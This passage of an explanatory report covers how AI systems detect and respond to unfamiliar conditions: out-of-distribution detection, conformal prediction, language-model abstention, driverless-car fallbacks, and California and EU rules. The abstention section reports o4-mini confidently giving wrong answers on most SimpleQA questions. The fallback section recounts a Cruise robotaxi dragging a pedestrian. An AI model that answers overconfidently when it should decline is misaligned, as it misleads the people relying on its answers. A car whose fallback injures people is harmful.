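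Hein and colleagues also trained image classifiers to give every category the same probability when shown random noise. Confidence stayed high on slightly altered noise, so they searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that too. Confidence then fell on noise and on pictures from unrelated collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category to the classifier and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original categories. In a ReLU network, the extra category dominates far from the training data. But a photograph of a flooded street has ordinary pixel values, so the proof does not guarantee that the classifier will treat it as novel.

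### When detection cannot be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, given enough examples, the algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available detector in every setting under consideration. They prove that this is impossible when familiar and novel inputs can overlap.

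Suppose 10 percent of a gauge's ordinary readings are between 4 and 5 metres, and a new kind of flood always produces readings in that range. A detector that flags the range will wrongly flag 10 percent of ordinary readings, but one that doesn't will miss every flood of this kind. Flagging the range produces fewer errors overall only if these floods make up more than about 9 percent of cases, and their share cannot be estimated from training data that contains none of them.

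A detector cannot always learn to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, even when the two do not overlap. Fang and colleagues found that, without overlap, detectors based on fully connected neural networks can learn this only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also found more favourable conditions, including image tasks in which the novel pictures differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere and should design different ones for different settings.

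Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish a strict standard, in which the same number of training examples must be enough for all cases, from a looser one, in which the number can vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the looser standard, but a developer may not know in advance how many examples her case requires.

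### Results on benchmarks

Benchmarks mix familiar pictures with pictures from other collections. According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), near tests use new categories that resemble the familiar ones, and far tests use very different pictures, such as handwritten digits. A common measure is the share of familiar pictures wrongly flagged as novel when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the novel ones, although some papers reverse the roles of familiar and novel.

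*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that several existing detectors do well on some picture collections and poorly on others. It also reports results for OpenMax, a 2016 detector that researchers still use as a baseline. The familiar pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. OpenMax had a false-alarm rate of 48.1 percent when the novel pictures came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection, and 23.3 percent when they were handwritten digits. Its average over six collections was 34.3 percent. *COOkeD* beat most competing detectors on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks, but two older methods did better on ImageNet-1K, the largest collection in the comparison.

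Test results depend heavily on the choice of pictures. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme" category, which includes microscope images of tumours shown to a classifier of everyday objects. It also notes that developers had designed and tuned most detectors on everyday photographs, so the researchers searched for new settings on each benchmark. Developers can't tune a detector this way for an unprecedented disaster, because no benchmark for one exists.

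It is also unclear whether a detector should accept a familiar object in an unfamiliar kind of picture. The "full-spectrum" test in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) requires the detector to accept damaged photographs and artistic renditions of known categories. This is reasonable if the classifier can still recognise the object. But in heavy rain, a classifier may often misidentify objects in a car's camera images even though they all belong to known categories, and the operator would want an alarm.

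### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers instead of an alarm. To use it for river forecasts, developers need past cases that the model did not train on. Suppose they have 99 such cases, and the 90th smallest forecast error is 0.4 metres. A new forecast of 3 metres then becomes a range of 2.6 to 3.4 metres. If new cases are like the old ones, the true height will be inside such a range at least 90 percent of the time, however inaccurate the model is. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, and the first 90 places are inside the range.

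The guarantee therefore depends on the new case resembling the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. A record flood breaks this assumption. Coverage can then fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, so if the two don't overlap, the guarantee no longer ensures any coverage. Even without a shift, the 90 percent is an average over all days. If floods occur on 1 percent of days, the range could miss the true height in every flood and still meet the guarantee.

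Some versions allow for change. If the only change is that some situations have become more common, developers can give more weight to past cases of those situations, but they cannot do this for a situation with no past cases. Another version widens the range after each miss and narrows it after each success, which keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target. Like EDF's self-updating electricity forecasts during the lockdown, this version needs time to adjust, so its range may still be wrong on the first night of a flood, when a town may need it.

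### Why most alarms are false

When novel cases are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one case in 10,000 is novel, and a detector flags 95 percent of novel cases and 5 percent of familiar ones. In a million cases, it catches 95 of the 100 novel ones and raises 49,995 false alarms on the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2 percent, are correct.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be right. At OpenMax's average false-alarm rate of 34.3 percent, only about one alarm in 3,600 would be right. A car that ran the detector with the 5 percent rate once a minute would raise about 30 false alarms in a ten-hour day, so it could not safely stop in the road for each one.

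Other evidence can make the same alarm much more useful. If one case in ten is novel during a severe storm, 68 percent of the detector's alarms are correct. An operator could have its cars respond more strongly to alarms while a weather warning is in force. The operator could also count alarms across the fleet. If 800 cars each run the detector once, about 40 false alarms are normal, and more than 60 would be rare if the cars' errors were independent. Several hundred would suggest a common cause, such as a blackout, even though no single alarm is reliable.

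### Models that decline to answer

A language model can abstain, or decline to answer, when it is uncertain. Whether it should abstain depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of four points, the threshold is 80 percent. A model can follow this rule only if it estimates its own chances accurately, and its estimate may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

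In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the questions, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. Ranking the models by accuracy alone rewards guessing and puts o4-mini first. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and declining scores zero, GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.82 points per question and o4-mini averages −2.76. Under that scoring, both models would have done better to decline every question.

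Better reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at judging when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no answer or left out necessary information. Further training in reasoning made the models an average of 24 percent worse at abstaining. Newer models may have improved, but in Fadurudeen's test with weather alerts, telling a 2026 model to disclose what it could not see did not help.

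An agent can also ask a person for help instead of giving up, as a driverless car does at a dark traffic signal. This works only if someone is available to answer.

### Stopping, pulling over, handing over and withdrawing

No fallback is safe everywhere. The table compares the main ones for a driverless car.

| Response | When it works well | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Slow street, little traffic | Fast road, rising water, or the only road out of an evacuation zone |
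| Pull over | Free space at the roadside | Flooded or burning verge, or a person under the car |
| Hand control to a human | Alert driver with time to react, or a working link to remote staff | Distracted driver, failed network or overloaded staff |
| Withdraw before the event | Forecast storm, with other transport available | Residents who need the vehicles in order to leave |

A self-driving car that stops on an evacuation route because smoke has blinded its cameras may protect its passengers from a collision but trap everyone behind it. If the only lane out of town carries 1,000 cars an hour, a 30-minute blockage holds up 500. Driving slowly through the smoke may be safer, even though the car is outside the conditions it was designed for.

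Pulling over can also do harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had misjudged the collision and tried to pull out of traffic. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact.

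A false alarm can trigger a harmful fallback too. In 2021, a diagnostic program in a Pony.ai test car in California apparently mistook a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Handing control to a human takes longer than 2.5 seconds unless the person is already watching the road. If a driver takes ten seconds to look up and understand what is happening, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in that time.

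The same problem arises outside transport. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave some of them in the old system and some in the new one.

### When too many systems ask for help

Suppose remote staff can clear 100 requests a minute and a disaster produces 150. The queue grows by 50 a minute, so after 20 minutes 1,000 requests are waiting. A new request then takes ten minutes to reach the front, even though the staff are working as fast as before. If arrivals fall to 80 a minute at that point, the staff need another 50 minutes to clear the backlog.

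Operators can hire more staff, but in this example 50 percent more would only just keep up, and the extra staff would have little to do on ordinary days. Staff can also answer the most urgent requests first. If 5 percent of requests come from cars that are blocking an emergency vehicle, staff can answer those almost at once while the other cars wait slightly longer, provided that the cars or the staff can identify the urgent cases.

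A time limit also helps. If a car receives no answer within a minute, it could move to the kerb on its own, provided it has already checked for space there. Developers also have to make this second fallback work when the network fails, because a car without a connection cannot detect whether its request is in the queue or never arrived.

### Design limits and weather forecasts

The operational design domain is useful as a limit only if a car or its operator can tell when conditions are outside it. Speed and location are easy to measure. Rain is harder to set a limit for, because the rate of rainfall does not show where water will collect. An operator can therefore set cautious limits in advance, such as closing low-lying roads to its cars during a flood watch, instead of relying on each car to recognise deep water.

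Forecasts also allow an operator to withdraw the whole fleet, as Waymo did before a storm in November 2026. Withdrawal is worthwhile when the probability of a flood is above C/L, where C is the cost of withdrawing and L is the loss it prevents if a flood occurs. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the operator should withdraw at any probability above 5 percent. Just above this threshold, about 19 in 20 withdrawals will turn out to be unnecessary. Passengers and city officials may see these as mistakes, even though the policy is sound.

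The rule depends on accurate probabilities. AI weather models tend to underestimate the heaviest rain, so an operator that relies on one could withdraw its cars too rarely. Timing also matters. Hundreds of cars returning to a depot during an evacuation add to the traffic, but if the operator waits for certainty, its cars may already be in floodwater.

### What California requires

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain. The company must list the weather and other conditions in which the vehicles cannot operate reliably, and describe how they react to those conditions. The company chooses the reaction, and the permitted options include a human takeover, moving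 out of the traffic lanes, and continuing to a place where the car can make a controlled stop.

Before deployment, a company has to test its light vehicles for at least 50,000 miles on public roads throughout the intended domain. If a certain kind of failure never occurred in that distance, the rule of three would imply only that it happens less than about once in 16,700 miles. The test also might not include a flood.

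The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Emergency officials can now send a company a message that closes an area to its vehicles. The company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the cars may take longer to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars already inside must leave, but a car stuck in traffic or without a connection may be unable to. A city also has to set up the messaging in advance, because a company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information after an official asks for it.

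Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the December 2025 backlog, Waymo kept one dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. The 30-second limit does not cover requests for advice from the cars, so a company could meet it while its cars waited ten minutes for a response.

The rules distinguish remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving, from remote assistants, who give the car information or new goals. Both need training and a driving licence, which may come from another country. They must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. Companies must also have a backup communications network and describe what the car can do if the link fails.

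New reports on immobilised cars have to include how long each car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several stopped at once. This information would have been valuable after the San Francisco blackout, but a car counts as immobilised only if someone had to retrieve or drive it. At most 63 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages that day would have qualified.

California's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, hours, roads or weather conditions without suspending its whole permit. Police can also send companies notices of traffic violations, though the rules set no specific penalty for these notices. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for the notices.

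### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components of critical infrastructure. Under *Article 15*, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and may use backup or fail-safe plans to make it robust. The article sets no failure rate and does not define which unusual conditions a system must withstand. It encourages the development of benchmarks, which may eventually make the duty more specific.

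These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a flood-control system installed in 2027 could stay outside Article 15 for years.

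Driverless cars are a special case because the Act places motor vehicles in Section B of its Annex I, a group of products with their own safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains, in discussing machinery that the Omnibus moved into the same group, that only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to such products. Article 15 is not one of them, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A robotaxi's legal duties in a European flood will therefore depend mainly on those rules.
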